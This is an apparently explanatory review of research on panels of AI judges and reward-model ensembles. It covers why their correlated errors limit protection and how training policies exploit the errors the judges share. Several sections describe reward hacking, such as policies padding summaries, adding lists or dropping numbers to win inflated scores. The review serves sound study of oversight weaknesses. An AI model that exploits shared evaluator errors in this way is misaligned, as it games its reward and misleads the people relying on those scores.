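Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each of these questions came with 100 human answers, and the most common one counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

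The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation of independent judges who have the same individual error rates.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
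| Which response is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs an answer key to find out which judge is best. On the first set, the average member was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4 or 5 percentage points. A panel is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust, but it provides much less protection than nine separate opinions would suggest.

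Kohli tried combining the votes in ways that weighted judges by their accuracy or estimated each judge's typical mistakes, but the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Other tests of panels have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested every possible three-judge jury from its five best small judges, and the most accurate jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

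Using more accurate models as judges may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. A panel of more accurate judges will make fewer mistakes, but its members may share a larger proportion of them.

### Judges built differently

If models share mistakes because they work in similar ways, a different type of judge might help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and human ratings served as the correct answers.

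In 84 verdicts, a decision model called Jev was both wrong and highly confident. Three language models judging the same cases gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often the language models gave that answer in comparable cases. For a second decision model, from another company, the rate was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. Juries that combined the different types of judge didn't significantly beat the most accurate single judge.

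Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about the criteria. Most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the human raters had disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. In that case, every judge given those criteria would miss the same conventions, and adding more judges wouldn't fix that.

### Why training makes shared errors worse

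These studies tested judges on responses that nobody had optimised for high scores. But training a policy on the judges' combined scores moves it towards whatever errors remain in those scores.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks the individual parts but leaves the shared part intact. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, the whole panel is likely to have overrated that response.

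They also prove a limit on how much the winner's score overstates its quality. If errors are normally distributed and average out to zero for each question, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v ln K),

where K is the number of responses and v is the variance of the error in the panel's average score. Suppose v is 1 for a single judge. For seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.68, v is about 0.73. The limit is then the same for one judge choosing among 10 responses as for seven judges choosing among 24. A little more searching can therefore cancel the protection that six extra judges provide, at least as far as this guarantee goes.

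An error that all the judges share causes no disagreement, so looking for responses that divide the judges won't reveal that someone is exploiting it. If five judges all give a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have a feature that leads every judge to add 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling such cases apart requires evidence beyond the panel's scores or further assumptions about the errors.

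### Panels of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested panels of reward models, called ensembles, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the models' starting values and the order of the training examples. As in the earlier work on overoptimisation, a larger reward model stood in for human judgment.

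They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score (worst-case scoring), and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models' scores differed. Suppose three models give one response 9, 4 and 5 and another response 6, 5 and 6. The first has the higher average, 6 against about 5.7, but worst-case scoring ranks the second higher, 5 against 4, because one model's high score can't make up for low scores from the others.

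The researchers chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, using reward models trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. True quality eventually fell when they selected by average score, but not when they used worst-case scoring or the disagreement penalty. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

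Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into several reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different initial training runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one. When a single reward model was used to pick the best of several summaries, its choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared initial training and 90% for one with separate initial training.

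But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the members shared. After training, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which made numerical errors easy to avoid. Worst-case scoring can't prevent this, because if all five scores are too high, the lowest is too high as well.

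*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically for reward models drawn at random from the same training process. As more reward models are added, a policy trained on their average score performs more like one trained on the average of every reward model the process could produce. The remaining difference shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the training process is biased, averaging more models brings the score closer to that bias.

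Later work has tried to make the same defence stronger or reduce the compute it needs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends worst-case scoring by calculating an adversarial reward and training the policy to do well even under that, instead of using the lowest score from a few actual models. It reports better worst-case results than earlier methods. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes merging several components into one reward model, because ensembles often take more compute to train or run.

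Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on school mathematics, choosing among 32 answers from a very small model. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average. None of the five alternatives to a plain average, including worst-case scoring, picked correct answers significantly more often. The small model was right only 3% of the time, so the methods could not differ much. Even so, the result suggests that the scoring rule matters less than whether the judges share errors.

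### Panels that judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the study of people's beliefs about supersonic aircraft and other technologies, also combined participants' answers into group decisions. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the groups read a debate and 62.5% afterwards. A vote that gave more weight to confident participants was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any method.

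Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individually, the same people were right slightly less than half the time before the debate and about 61% of the time after it. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, voting lowered accuracy before the debate and raised it afterwards. The gain after the debate was about 1 percentage point with an ordinary vote and about 4 with a weighted vote. Weighting may have helped because more confident participants were right more often. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time.

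Talking the question over didn't help. Accuracy was 63.0% before people discussed the debate with each other and 62.2% afterwards.

Debate did not significantly help the AI panels under any voting rule. The table shows the results for panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three judges, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |
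| Seven judges, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% |

Growing from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve final accuracy either. With a majority vote, it went from 53.8% to 56.3%.

These panels faced an unusually hard test because each judge had an assigned belief, as in some of the single-judge tests, and in half of the panels the majority's belief was false. Accuracy near 50% before the debate is therefore mostly a result of the design. Debate rarely overcame a mistaken majority, but the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary panel would have one.

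Discussion between AI judges often made them conform. In three-judge panels of the same model, a lone correct judge gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring a unanimous decision lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The exception was panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Judges in a mistaken minority changed their minds 27.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for judges in a correct minority. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or backgrounds caused the improvement.

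### What might make a panel harder to exploit

Using different models helps somewhat, but which company made a model is a poor guide to how much its errors differ from those of other models. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. A developer would do better to measure errors on questions with known answers and choose judges that fail on different ones. If that lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2. Nobody has shown how to achieve this reliably, and judges that fail on different test questions could still share a weakness that is discovered only during training.

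Having judges vote without talking to each other takes little compute and has more consistent support. Voting beat forced consensus among AI judges in the debate experiments, and Laddha and colleagues found that debate between judges lowered their accuracy in every arrangement they tried, though discussion did help the diverse seven-judge panels. But separate voting only preserves whatever independence the judges already have, and copies of the same model can make the same mistake without talking to each other.

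Human panel members probably make more independent errors than AI members. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three leading AI models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Seven forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, while seven with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2. However, the human and AI figures come from different studies, so part of the gap may be due to differences in the questions.

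Kohli also estimates that human panels were equivalent to about twice as many independent judges as the AI panel. That comparison favours people, because the most common human answer counted as correct. If most people shared a mistake, it would have counted as correct too. People share biases that a policy could exploit, such as verbosity bias.

So far, little evidence supports mixing people and AI models in one panel. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of people who discussed a debate with two AI models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had told each AI model to defend a different answer, so the models acted more like extra debaters than fellow judges.

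If a developer picks a judge at random from a fixed group each time a response is scored during training, the response's expected reward is the group's average score. Over many rounds, the policy has the same incentive as if the whole group had judged every response. This takes less compute than using all the judges every time, but it still rewards responses that exploit the errors the judges share. New judges would help only if they didn't share those errors.

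A judge kept out of training is more useful for detecting exploitation than for preventing it. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with two evaluators they had not used in training. One had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models, and the other was a general-purpose model that had not. They found more reward hacking with the general-purpose model, which suggests that a judge kept out of training should also have a different source of information from the judges used in it.

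Afrin and Shihab show that even a good outside check can mislead, because its own random errors look exactly like errors that the whole panel shares. Using two checks whose errors are unrelated solves this in theory, and an answer key combined with a separate model might come close. But when they tried to use this method to guarantee a limit on the error for real mathematics answers, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful limit. They estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs.

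Developers also have to avoid using the hidden judge to choose which version of a model to release. Otherwise they will select versions that benefit from the judge's errors, as can happen with voters on the chatbot leaderboard.
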